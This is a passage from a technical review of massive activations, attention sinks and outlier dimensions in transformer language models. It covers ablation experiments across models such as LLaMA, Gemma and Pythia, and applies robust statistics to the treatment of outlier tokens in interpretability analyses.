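| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 310 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The paper concludes that the assumption holds approximately for only one of the six models, LLaMA-2-7B. The DeepSeek model comes close, so the count depends on the threshold used. The assumption clearly fails for the two Qwen models.

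The alternative is a gating channel, a coordinate that is extreme in the input to the feed-forward block. In one text in LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 was 8.8 at the first token, while every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. At the other four tokens, coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0. The paper then fed random vectors into the block. The output had massive activations when a vector's largest number was at coordinate 894, but none when it was at coordinate 0 or 1742.

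The paper also proves, without assuming that SiLU leaves its input unchanged, that the output grows with the square of the gating channel's value once that value is large enough. Some hidden units receive a large positive number, which SiLU passes on, and the rest receive a large negative number and switch off. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single hidden unit dominates those that stay active, and its output weights are concentrated on a few coordinates. The two accounts overlap, since a single coordinate is also a direction and both accounts lead to quadratic growth. The October version covers more models because it needs a weaker assumption, though it also notes that some models spread the effect over several channels.

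The fall in the first token's sink score from 0.89 to about 0.46, noted in the previous section, comes from an experiment on this channel. In ten ordinary sentences, the researchers changed only coordinate 894 of the first token, at the input to the amplifying block, and measured the score in the next layer. The score stayed near 0.89 when they lowered the coordinate from its natural value of 8.8 to 0 or −2.5. It fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below.

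In this experiment, a strongly negative value weakened the sink, but the sink survived when the value was 0, so the result does not show that the sink needs a large positive value. The remaining score of 0.46 is hard to interpret because sink scores are high in short texts. In a ten-token sentence, perfectly even attention would give the first token a score of 0.29.

### Why models learn attention sinks

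Good experimental evidence supports Xiao and colleagues' explanation that softmax forces a head to put its attention somewhere. Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters that differed only in the attention formula. With softmax, 18 per cent of heads had a sink at the first token. With a sigmoid, which lets the weights add up to any total, fewer than 1 per cent did. When they kept the sigmoid but divided each weight by the total, the rate rose to 30 per cent. The fixed total therefore matters more than the exponential function in softmax. In models with one billion parameters, replacing softmax with the plain sigmoid reduced the rate from 45 to 2 per cent and raised the prediction loss only from 3.07 to 3.10.

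Gu and colleagues then tested what a head needs from a sink by training models in which each head had an extra learned key with its value vector set to zero. They call this a key bias, because it works like a constant in the attention scores. In these models, the sink moved from the first token to the extra key, massive activations disappeared, and predictions were as good as before. Adding an extra value vector without a key changed almost nothing. When the extra key had a long value vector instead of a zero one, the sink moved back to the first token. A head apparently needs a key that absorbs surplus attention and a value that contributes almost nothing. This idea is compatible with the softmax explanation and adds detail to it. However, as the previous section noted, learned sink terms have not removed massive activations from every larger model.

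A default of this kind lets a head switch off on some inputs. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) identifies a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that attends to the sink on Wikipedia text but not on computer code from GitHub. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the BOS token the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and hardly any elsewhere. Both examples suggest that a head with a strong sink on one kind of text may be useful on another.

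Barbero and colleagues also propose that sinks help the model as a whole by slowing the mixing of information between tokens. After many layers of attention, this mixing could make the tokens' vectors too similar to tell apart. Their argument uses an upper bound on how much a change in one token's starting vector can affect another token's final vector. The bound adds up the contributions of all routes between the two tokens through the layers, where each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it. If heads that had spread their attention over ordinary tokens put 80 per cent of it on a sink, the other weights shrink to a fifth of their size, and a route with three steps between tokens contributes 125 times less. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model changing the starting vector would alter them too.

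Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further without the BOS token, and attention became more even. This is the expected result, but leaving out the BOS token may also give the model an unfamiliar kind of input, which could account for part of the difference.

Under the over-mixing argument, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report support for both predictions, including strong sinks in about 80 per cent of heads in LLaMA 3.1 405B. But Gu and colleagues compared five model families and found that sinks increased with size only in Pythia. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found almost no effect of text length: the sink ratio was 42 per cent in a model trained on texts of up to 256 tokens, and 46 per cent with a maximum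 of either 1,024 or 4,096.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude from the low sink ratio of the model trained only at late positions that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant tokens when nearby ones are enough. But they measured sinks on 64-token texts, and this model had no training loss at such early positions, which could partly explain the low ratio. Overall, the evidence that sinks absorb surplus attention is much stronger than the evidence that models need them to prevent over-mixing.

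### Suppressing sinks and massive activations separately

In standard models, the constant key links massive activations to sinks, but the models with altered normalization described earlier show that this link is not necessary. The table adds the perplexity (lower is better) of these and other models from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. All models except the one in the last row were trained on 100 billion tokens.

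| Change to the standard model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalizing attention inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Separate gate for each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
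| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

The two models with extra normalization, which lose most of their extreme values but keep their sinks, predict text slightly better than the standard model. Adding gates, which removes both, does not raise perplexity either. The evidence that removing sinks alone is harmless is weaker, because it depends on the models trained only at late positions, which have the measurement problem described above. Perplexity is also a single average, so it might change little even if a model lost a specific ability.

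These results conflict with part of Shi and colleagues' argument, which is that sinks form because the first token's vector collapses into one direction, not because of softmax. The models with extra normalization have sinks without massive activations, and Gu and colleagues removed both by replacing softmax. A narrower claim is still plausible, that heads in standard models rely on the constant vector to form their sinks, though they can learn other ways.

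If sinks can exist without massive activations, standard models must develop massive activations for some other reason. In 2026, Yihong Chen, Zhouchen Lin and Quanming Yao proposed one that concerns training. The optimizer uses gradients to adjust the weights. Because all later tokens attend to the sink, gradients from all of them accumulate there. RMSNorm divides the gradient at a token by the size of that token's vector, so a very large vector keeps the accumulated gradient small. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this by weakening the gradients through the value vectors. Massive activations shrank and the sinks remained, as expected under their explanation.

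*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) tests the relationship in a small model by removing large coordinates of the sink token one at a time. Whichever coordinate was removed, the gradient changed in inverse proportion to the norm of the whole vector. The outlier token's norm therefore matters more to the gradient than any single massive activation does.

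### How massive activations grow during training

Massive activations can grow and then shrink during training. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, nearly all large coordinates of the sink token followed this pattern. The main cause of the turning point was weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step.

McClendon and colleagues continued training from a point near the peak with different weight decay and learning rate settings. The median activation size kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11 per cent at a constant learning rate and by 18 per cent when the learning rate decreased in the usual way. The largest activation, however, only levelled off at a constant learning rate.

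They also varied the strength of weight decay, λ. (This λ has nothing to do with the eigenvalues above.) Stronger decay brought the peak forward and lowered it, and without decay there was no peak within the 40,000 training steps. The height of the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so four times as much decay halved it. A simple balance would produce this pattern. If the optimizer's push on a massive activation of size *m* weakens in proportion to 1/*m*, while the pull of weight decay grows in proportion to λ*m*, the two are equal when

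1/*m* ∝ λ*m*, and therefore *m* ∝ 1/√λ

McClendon and colleagues inferred the 1/*m* from the measured peaks, so the agreement is not an independent test. The balance also doesn't explain the decline after the peak, when the massive activation shrank even though the weights that produce it kept growing.

Weight decay tends to reduce the size of massive activations while, up to a point, encouraging sinks. The model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained without weight decay had a largest entry of 12,275, three times the standard value, but fewer sinks. Gu and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of heads with sinks from 18 to 41 per cent. At much higher settings, the models trained badly and the sinks disappeared.

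The ratio of the largest entry to the median can be a misleading measure of these changes. At one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, the ratio rose throughout training to about 400. The largest entry peaked halfway through and then fell, but the ratio kept rising because the median fell faster.

In Pythia-410M, the outliers also became concentrated in fewer coordinates during training. The sink token's three largest coordinates made up 55 per cent of its squared norm at step 16,000 and 99 per cent at the final step, 143,000. Removing three coordinates would therefore affect an early checkpoint very differently from a late one.

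Chance largely determines which coordinates become extreme. In three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed, the largest coordinates at the end were 357, 130 and 966 in the first run, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the first run, the final three were already the largest by about step 4,000. A list of outlier dimensions from one training run therefore can't be used to identify those in another, even when the architecture is the same.

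## Testing whether the model uses them

A model may depend on the size of its massive activations, and also on how they vary from one text to another. Researchers test for each by changing the activations while the model runs and measuring how much worse its predictions become. In many models, removing the massive activations ruins the output, but replacing them with their average value changes almost nothing.

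### Changing the computation and changing the analysis

An intervention changes an activation partway through the model's computation, so later layers use the changed value. Excluding a token from an analysis doesn't affect that computation, because the researcher removes the token's saved activations after the model has run.

If a researcher leaves the first token's row of activations out of the analysis of a 512-token text, the other 511 rows don't change, because the model has already computed them while attending to the first token. If the researcher instead sets the first token's massive activations to zero in an early layer, the other 511 rows change in later layers.

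Interventions therefore can't settle whether to exclude a token from an analysis. Even when a massive activation is essential to the model, a researcher studying ordinary tokens can have good reason to leave its row out of an average. Leaving the BOS token's row out of the table is also easily confused with leaving the token out of the input text, which is an intervention.

### Replacing massive activations with zero or with their average

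A massive activation is the sum of *m*, its average over many texts, and *d*, its deviation from that average in the current text. Setting the activation to zero removes both parts, while setting it to *m* removes only *d*.

Sun and colleagues compared setting the massive activations to zero with setting them to their average values in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. They changed the activations only in the output of the layer where they first appear, then let the rest of the computation continue normally. This changed at most four numbers per text in the smaller model and two in the larger one. They calculated the averages from 100 texts, and measured perplexity on three text collections and average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

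| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

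Random guessing would score about 40 per cent on these five tests, so the models without massive activations were no better than chance. The models evidently depend on the large values but depend little on how those values vary between texts. The variation is small anyway. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest activation averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1 per cent of the average's size.

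RMSNorm removes most of this variation from the input to later blocks. In the previous section's example, where the large entry was 3,000 and the rest of the vector had a length of 100, raising the entry to 3,150 changes its normalized value only from 63.96 to 63.97.

Because of RMSNorm, setting the entry to zero also enlarges the other entries. In the same example, they would reach the next block about 30 times larger than usual, so some of the damage may come from this unfamiliar input rather than from losing the large value. Sun and colleagues also set the same number of median-sized activations to zero, which did no harm, but changing 0.2 to 0 barely alters a vector. Setting the large value to its average is more informative because it keeps the vector close to its normal state.

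That comparison keeps the massive activations on the same tokens and leaves the thousands of smaller entries in those tokens' vectors unchanged. It therefore shows that the exact values of the massive activations hardly matter, but not that the whole vector is constant.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the experiment in many more models, with a BOS token before each text. It used separate averages for the first position and for later positions, because massive activations differ in size between them. The table gives WikiText perplexity for some of these models.

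| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

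Replacing the massive activations with their average was harmless in all of these models, but the effect of zeroing them ranged from catastrophic to barely noticeable. The paper found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing would harm. It tended to do the most harm in models whose massive activations appear suddenly, stay constant and then vanish abruptly. Gemma-7B is an exception, since its activations peak in the last layer.

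A small effect from removing massive activations doesn't prove that the model makes no use of them. In Falcon-2-11B, they grow in several steps, so later layers may rebuild what the researcher removed at the first step. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that when researchers masked the two or three massive tokens in an image, other tokens in the vision transformer became massive instead. It is worth plotting the norms again after an intervention to check that the outliers are gone.

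### Removing whole dimensions

The first experiments of this kind removed whole dimensions from BERT at every token. Each BERT layer ends with a normalization step that has a learned scale and bias for each dimension. Kovaleva and colleagues set both to zero for dimensions 308 and 381 in all 12 layers, changing 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. The loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on predicting hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while removing two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, removing two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

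GPT-2 was less sensitive. Removing one dimension raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but removing six made its perplexity more than 300 times higher.

The damage to BERT also depended on the task, which a single overall score would not have shown. Removing dimension 308 lowered the score on a test of sentence similarity by 23.4 points, but the score on a test of grammar by only 2.2. Removing dimension 381 lowered the same scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points.

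In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-2, Pythia-410M and Llama-3-8B. Li clamped the three dimensions with massive activations in each model, holding each one after every layer at either zero or its median at that layer. When only a few tokens are extreme, the median is close to an ordinary token's value, so both settings remove the massive activations. By contrast, the average that Sun and colleagues used preserved the large values.

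| Model | Attention on BOS: before | After | Loss: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 54.7% | 55.0% | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 64.0% | 71.3% | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.5% | 4.9% | 3.2 | 14.1 |

Clamping three random dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18. Llama's loss of 14.1 is worse than the 11.8 it would get by giving every token in its vocabulary the same probability.

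The three dimensions produce the attention sink in Llama but not in GPT-2 or Pythia. When Llama's sink disappeared, its attention spread over many tokens instead of moving to the current or previous one. GPT-2 and Pythia kept their sinks, but their predictions also became much worse, so they must use these dimensions for something else.

Li attributes the difference to architecture, since Llama uses RMSNorm and the other two use LayerNorm. But the models also differ in size and training data, and comparing only three models can't show which factor is responsible. The experiment used only eight texts, and Li does not specify which of the two clamping values produced the figures. Clamping a dimension at every token also removes any information it carries at ordinary tokens, so the rise in loss can't be attributed to the outlier tokens alone.

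*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (November 2026) argues that massive activations might also make a model more stable. In a simple network, a hidden unit switches on only if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive. If a massive activation contributes 50 to that sum and the rest contributes between −2 and 2, a small change to the input can't switch the unit off. The paper proves a general version of this for networks without attention or normalization.

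To test the idea in transformers, the researchers set the largest activations to zero, then made tiny changes to the input, chosen to alter the model's prediction. In the language models, they made these changes to the token embeddings.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | None | 71.9% | 39.8% |
| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% |
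| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Small GPT trained on Shakespeare | None | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia-160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% |

The results fit the theory, but a badly damaged model might be easier to attack for other reasons. Random activations are a weak control because they are much smaller than the extreme ones. A fairer control would change other parts of the vector enough to lower accuracy by the same amount. The evidence from Pythia-160M is especially weak, since the attack changed over 93 per cent of its predictions even with all activations intact. In both language models, the extreme values occur at every token, so these results concern outlier dimensions, not outlier tokens.

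### Whether a model can learn to do without them

Removing something from a finished model shows what that model depends on, but another model might do the same task without it. Kovaleva and colleagues tested this with dimensions 308 and 381. Removing them after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task) lowered scores by up to 44.1 points, while removing them before fine-tuning lowered no score by more than 2.9 points.

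Shi and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-4B when they set part of the first token's input to the attention blocks to zero, from the layer where massive activations appear onward. They started with the dimensions with the largest learned RMSNorm scales.

| Share of dimensions set to zero | Average score on five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 64.4 |
| 10–70%, no retraining | 64.6–64.9 |
| 100%, no retraining | 37.9 |
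| 100%, also during fine-tuning | 62.2 |

The model therefore needs some, but not all, of the input from the first token. Fine-tuning makes up for most of the loss. The small gains from partial masking depend on which dimensions are masked. Performance dropped substantially when Shi and colleagues masked random dimensions or those with the largest activations.

These results agree with the training experiments in the previous section, where models with gated attention had few massive activations and predicted text just as well. Massive activations are essential to many trained models, but models can learn to work without them.

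### Whether outlier tokens carry information about the text

At each layer, a BOS token at the start of a text has the same vector in every text, apart from rounding errors, because the first token can attend only to itself. Its vector therefore carries no information about the text. If a model has no BOS token, the first token's vector can depend on which token it is, but not on anything after it.

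Even that dependence is weak. Shi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-4B, which has no BOS token, the first token's vector still points in almost the same direction for different texts once the massive activations have appeared. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that the value vectors of sink tokens also vary much less than those of other tokens.

A vector that is the same in every text can still be useful to the model. *Contribution Weights*, a 2026 paper, set the first token's value vectors to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, after finding that these vectors tend to point away from those of meaningful tokens. It concludes that the sink actively suppresses weak, irrelevant contributions from other tokens, which a constant vector could do.

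The argument about the first position doesn't apply to outlier tokens later in a text. The first full stop in LLaMA2-7B can attend to everything before it, and the model has to predict the next token from the full stop's final vector. Either the smaller entries of that vector hold information about the preceding text, or the last layers have to collect it again. Replacing the massive activations with their average doesn't show which of these happens, because it leaves the smaller entries unchanged.

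*BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that sinks in vision-language models encode global information that affects the output. A sink within or after the image could do this, but a BOS token placed before the image can't contain information about it.

The attention that a sink receives also depends on the queries of later tokens, so it can vary between datasets. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured attention to the first token in the chat version of OLMo-2-7B. The threshold that selected the 15 per cent of heads with the most attention on that token was 7.7 per cent of attention on MMLU (academic knowledge), 10.9 per cent on WinoGrande (pronoun understanding) and 26.5 per cent on PIQA (practical reasoning). The selected heads were concentrated in late layers for MMLU and in early layers for PIQA.

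Some of this difference may come from text length, since the first token usually gets a larger share of attention in shorter texts. In the paper's accuracy tests, MMLU and WinoGrande questions came after five worked examples, and PIQA questions came after none. The measurements also compare whole datasets, so they don't show how much the sink varies between individual prompts. *A Refined Analysis* found no massive activations in the base version of OLMo-2-7B, so the difference is evidence about attention sinks and doesn't show that the vectors of outlier tokens vary with the text.

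### Whether outlier dimensions carry information about the text

The evidence that outlier dimensions carry information is better, because these dimensions have values at every token. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) compared the values in BERT's dimensions 308 and 381 with how often each token occurs in text like BERT's training data. Token frequency correlated much more strongly with these values than with those in random dimensions. The overall pattern remained without BERT's special tokens, which mark the beginning and end of a text.

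Puccetti and colleagues then tested whether token frequency causes outlier dimensions. They trained three small BERT models on differently prepared text and removed the most damaging outlier dimension from each.

| Training text | Accuracy of full model | Without the dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator token only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
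| Separator after every sentence, many common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Making common words less frequent in the text nearly eliminated the model's dependence on a single dimension. But it also made the text less coherent and the model worse, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the result.

Frequency also matters in newer models, though perhaps in a different way. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier dimensions in the last layer of many language models push predictions towards frequent words. Other dimensions can outweigh this push when a rarer word fits better. However, when Puccetti and colleagues removed the outlier dimensions from BERT, the model predicted frequent words more often, not less. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the two studies examined different kinds of models and Puccetti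 and colleagues removed the dimensions from every layer, but "outlier dimensions encode frequency" is too simple a summary of them.

Outlier dimensions can also reflect a text's subject. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) set one dimension at a time to zero in every layer and tested the model on 57 academic subjects, with 50 questions each. Removing the most damaging dimension for each subject lowered average accuracy from 56.5 to 42.0 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and from 73.3 to 22.0 per cent in Qwen3-8B. These drops are somewhat inflated, because Roh and colleagues chose the worst dimension using the same questions. When they chose the dimension with the largest average activation on separate questions, removing it still lowered accuracy by 11.4 percentage points on average.

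They then looked at which tokens had the highest values in these dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B, dimension 1046 was high for numbers and mathematical symbols, and dimension 2106 for biological terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation". Dimension 334 was high for words related to the topic of the text. In the biology questions, 84 of the 100 tokens with the highest values in this dimension were biological terms, and in the mathematics questions, 53 of the top 100 were mathematical terms.

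Dimension 334 also has a massive activation at the BOS token. In one biology question, its value was 2,048 at BOS, 324 at the next token, "The", and 147 at "biology". It was also 132 at "school" and 130 at "harvested", so much of its value at ordinary tokens may be unrelated to the topic. Excluding the BOS token's row would remove the 2,048 without losing any information about the question, while excluding dimension 334 would also remove whatever it encodes about the topic at every other token.

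## Choosing between exclusion, clipping and reweighting

The right treatment for outlier tokens depends on what the analysis is meant to estimate and for which tokens. Excluding the outliers is suitable for studying ordinary tokens, but studying everything a layer computes requires the unaltered data. Clipping and reweighting are compromises, most useful when no clear gap separates outliers from ordinary tokens or when a method has to process every token. Robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few extreme values can't ruin, makes it possible to compare these treatments, although statisticians developed much of it for data containing errors, and outlier tokens are not errors.

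### An example with 128 tokens

Suppose a text has 128 tokens, one with a norm of 3,000 and 127 with a norm of 100. The sum of squares is

3,000² + 127 × 100² = 10,270,000

and the outlier contributes 9,000,000 of it, or 87.6 per cent. The mean norm is 123 and the median is 100. The table shows how these figures change under different treatments. Clipping a norm here means shrinking the whole vector until it has the maximum length.

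| Treatment | Mean norm | Outlier's share of the sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 122.7 | 87.6% |
| Exclude the outlier | 100.0 | 0% |
| Clip norms at 1,000 | 107.0 | 44.1% |
| Clip norms at 300 | 101.6 | 6.6% |
| Clip norms at 100 | 100.0 | 0.8% |
| Multiply vectors longer than 100 by (100/norm)² | 99.2 | under 0.001% |

The median norm is 100 in every row, so a researcher who only wants a typical norm can report the median and leave the data alone. No equally simple statistic can replace the share of the sum of squares, which ranges from 0.8 to 44.1 per cent depending on the clipping limit. Readers therefore learn little from "we clipped outliers" unless the researcher also gives the limit.

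### Influence and breakdown

The influence function measures how strongly an estimate responds to a small amount of data at one value. Let *T* be the estimate, *F* the distribution of the data, and Δ*z* a distribution with all its weight at the value *z*. The influence function is

IF(*z*) = limit, as ε goes to 0, of [*T*((1 − ε)*F* + εΔ*z*) − *T*(*F*)] / ε

If *T* is the mean and *m* is its value for *F*, mixing in a share ε at *z* changes the mean to (1 − ε)*m* + ε*z*. Subtracting *m* and dividing by ε gives *z* − *m*, which grows without limit as *z* grows. In the example, adding the outlier to the 127 ordinary tokens raises the mean norm by (3,000 − 100)/128, or 22.7. An outlier with a norm of 6,000 would raise it by 46.1.

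Squared quantities are more sensitive to outliers. The outlier raises the mean squared norm from 10,000 to about 80,000, and an outlier of 6,000 would raise it to about 291,000. Variances, covariances and principal components all depend on squares. A distant value, by contrast, shifts the median by the same amount however distant it is.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of the data that, if replaced, can move the estimate arbitrarily far. It is 1/*n* for the mean of *n* values, because replacing one value is enough, and about 50 per cent for the median. No sensible estimate of a centre can have a higher breakdown point, because once more than half the data is replaced, the outliers are the majority.

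The two measures describe different properties of an estimate. An estimate can have a high breakdown point and still be inaccurate, because the breakdown point only marks when the error becomes unlimited. *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, a chapter of a recent textbook on high-dimensional data, makes this criticism using the example below.

### Trimming, winsorizing and Huber weights

The trimmed mean leaves out a fixed share α of the values at each end. Sort the *n* values from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and let *k* be α*n*, rounded down. Then

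trimmed mean = (*x*ₖ₊₁ + … + *x*ₙ₋ₖ) / (*n* − 2*k*)

Winsorizing keeps all *n* values but replaces the *k* smallest with *x*ₖ₊₁ and the *k* largest with *x*ₙ₋ₖ:

winsorized mean = [*k* *x*ₖ₊₁ + (*x*ₖ₊₁ + … + *x*ₙ₋ₖ) + *k* *x*ₙ₋ₖ] / *n*

In the example, *k* is 6 and both means are exactly 100 when α is 5 per cent, but when α is 0.5 per cent, *k* is 0, so neither formula changes anything.

*Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) gives α as the breakdown point of the α-trimmed mean, because more than α*n* outliers on one side leave at least one in the average. The winsorized mean also has breakdown point α, because with that many outliers the replacement value is itself an outlier.

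Trimming removes the same number of values from both ends, whether or not they are outliers, so a 5 per cent trimmed mean of the 128 norms drops the outlier and 11 ordinary tokens. Excluding tokens by the size of their norms removes only the outlier from this text and nothing from a text without outliers.

Huber weights, named after the statistician Peter Huber, reduce the weight of a value in proportion to its distance from the centre once that distance exceeds a limit *k*:

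*T* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ = min(1, *k* / |*x*ᵢ − *T*|)

The weights depend on *T*, so the calculation starts with *T* at the median and repeats until *T* stops changing. Researchers usually set *k* to a multiple, such as 1.5, of a robust measure of spread. The ordinary norms in the example are all equal, so their spread is zero. If the spread were 10 instead, *k* would be 15, the outlier's weight would be 0.005, and *T* would be about 100.1.

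Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proved a breakdown point of 50 per cent for a class of estimates that includes this one. A very large *k* gives the ordinary mean, and a *k* close to 0 gives the median.

| Estimate of the average norm | Value in the example | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 122.7 | 1/128 |
| Trimmed mean, α = 5% | 100.0 | 5% |
| Winsorized mean, α = 5% | 100.0 | 5% |
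| Huber weights, *k* = 15 | 100.1 | 50% |
| Median | 100.0 | 50% |

Using a robust estimator reduces precision when the data contain no outliers. For normally distributed data, the median of 100 values is about as precise as the mean of 64. But Hampel describes a calculation by John Tukey in which a small share of the values comes from a distribution three times as wide as the rest. When that share is 10 per cent, the mean is less precise than the median, while a 6 per cent trimmed mean remains close to the best possible. A share of 0.18 per cent is enough to make the average absolute deviation a better measure of spread than the standard deviation. One outlier in 128 tokens is a larger share, 0.78 per cent, and outlier tokens are far more extreme than the outliers in Tukey's calculation.

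The choice among robust methods often matters less than the decision to use one. Hampel reanalysed a well-known set of ten measurements of how much more sleep one drug gave than another. Nine lay between 0 and 2.4 hours, and one was 4.6 hours. The mean was 1.58 hours, while about ten robust estimates all fell between 1.24 and 1.40 hours.

In simulations by Tukey that Hampel summarizes, rules that reject any value beyond a cutoff did about as well as the best alternatives when the outliers were far from the other data. They did considerably worse when the data had many moderately large values, because the line between good and bad values was then artificial. Hampel preferred redescending weights, which stay at full strength near the centre, decline with distance and finally reach zero.

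Almost any cutoff gives the same result in LLaMA2-13B, but the largest activations in Mixtral-8x7B decline gradually, so reducing them smoothly is easier to defend than applying a cutoff.

### Averages of whole vectors

Activations are vectors, and a vector has no single order from smallest to largest. The geometric median extends the median to vectors by choosing the point *θ* with the smallest total distance to the data:

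*θ* = the point that minimizes ‖*x*₁ − *θ*‖ + … + ‖*x*ₙ − *θ*‖

At the geometric median *θ*, the unit vectors pointing towards the data points normally sum to zero. An outlier contributes only one unit vector, however far away it is. If *θ* moved very far from the ordinary tokens, their unit vectors would all point in nearly the same direction, and a minority of outliers couldn't cancel them. The breakdown point is therefore 50 per cent.

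Suppose the 127 ordinary vectors in the example point in unrelated directions. The outlier moves the mean vector by about 3,000/128, or 23, in its own direction. It moves the geometric median by only about 100/127, or 0.8.

The geometric median is less accurate when many outliers lie on the same side. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, show that a share ε of outliers in *d* dimensions can cause an error proportional to ε√*d* if they all lie in the same direction from the centre. This is their worst case, in which an adversary chooses the outliers, but language models produce something close to it because their outlier tokens have nearly identical directions. If 13 of the 128 tokens were outliers, the geometric median would move by about 11.

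Another option is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each dimension separately. The textbook chapter uses it to show the limits of the breakdown point, because this median has the best possible one, 50 per cent, but its error can also grow with √*d*. The Tukey median, a point with many data points on both sides of it in every direction, has a lower breakdown point but a much smaller worst-case error. It is too slow to compute in thousands of dimensions.

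Massive activations are unusual because they occupy only one or a few dimensions, which helps the coordinate-wise median. The next table gives the expected errors in estimating the centre of the ordinary tokens in a larger invented dataset. The dataset has 100,000 tokens with 4,096 dimensions each. One token in 128 is an outlier of norm 3,000 along a single dimension. The ordinary tokens are independent and normally distributed around their centre, at a typical distance of 100.

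| Estimate | Approximate error |
|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 23 |
| Geometric median of all tokens | 0.85 |
| Coordinate-wise median of all tokens | 0.40 |
| Mean of the ordinary tokens | 0.32 |

More texts would not improve the first two estimates much, because each text adds another outlier. Exclusion is the most accurate, although Diakonikolas and Kane warn against relying on it in high dimensions, where an adversary can place outliers that look normal individually but together shift the mean. Outlier tokens in language models are easy to recognize individually, so the warning applies less here.

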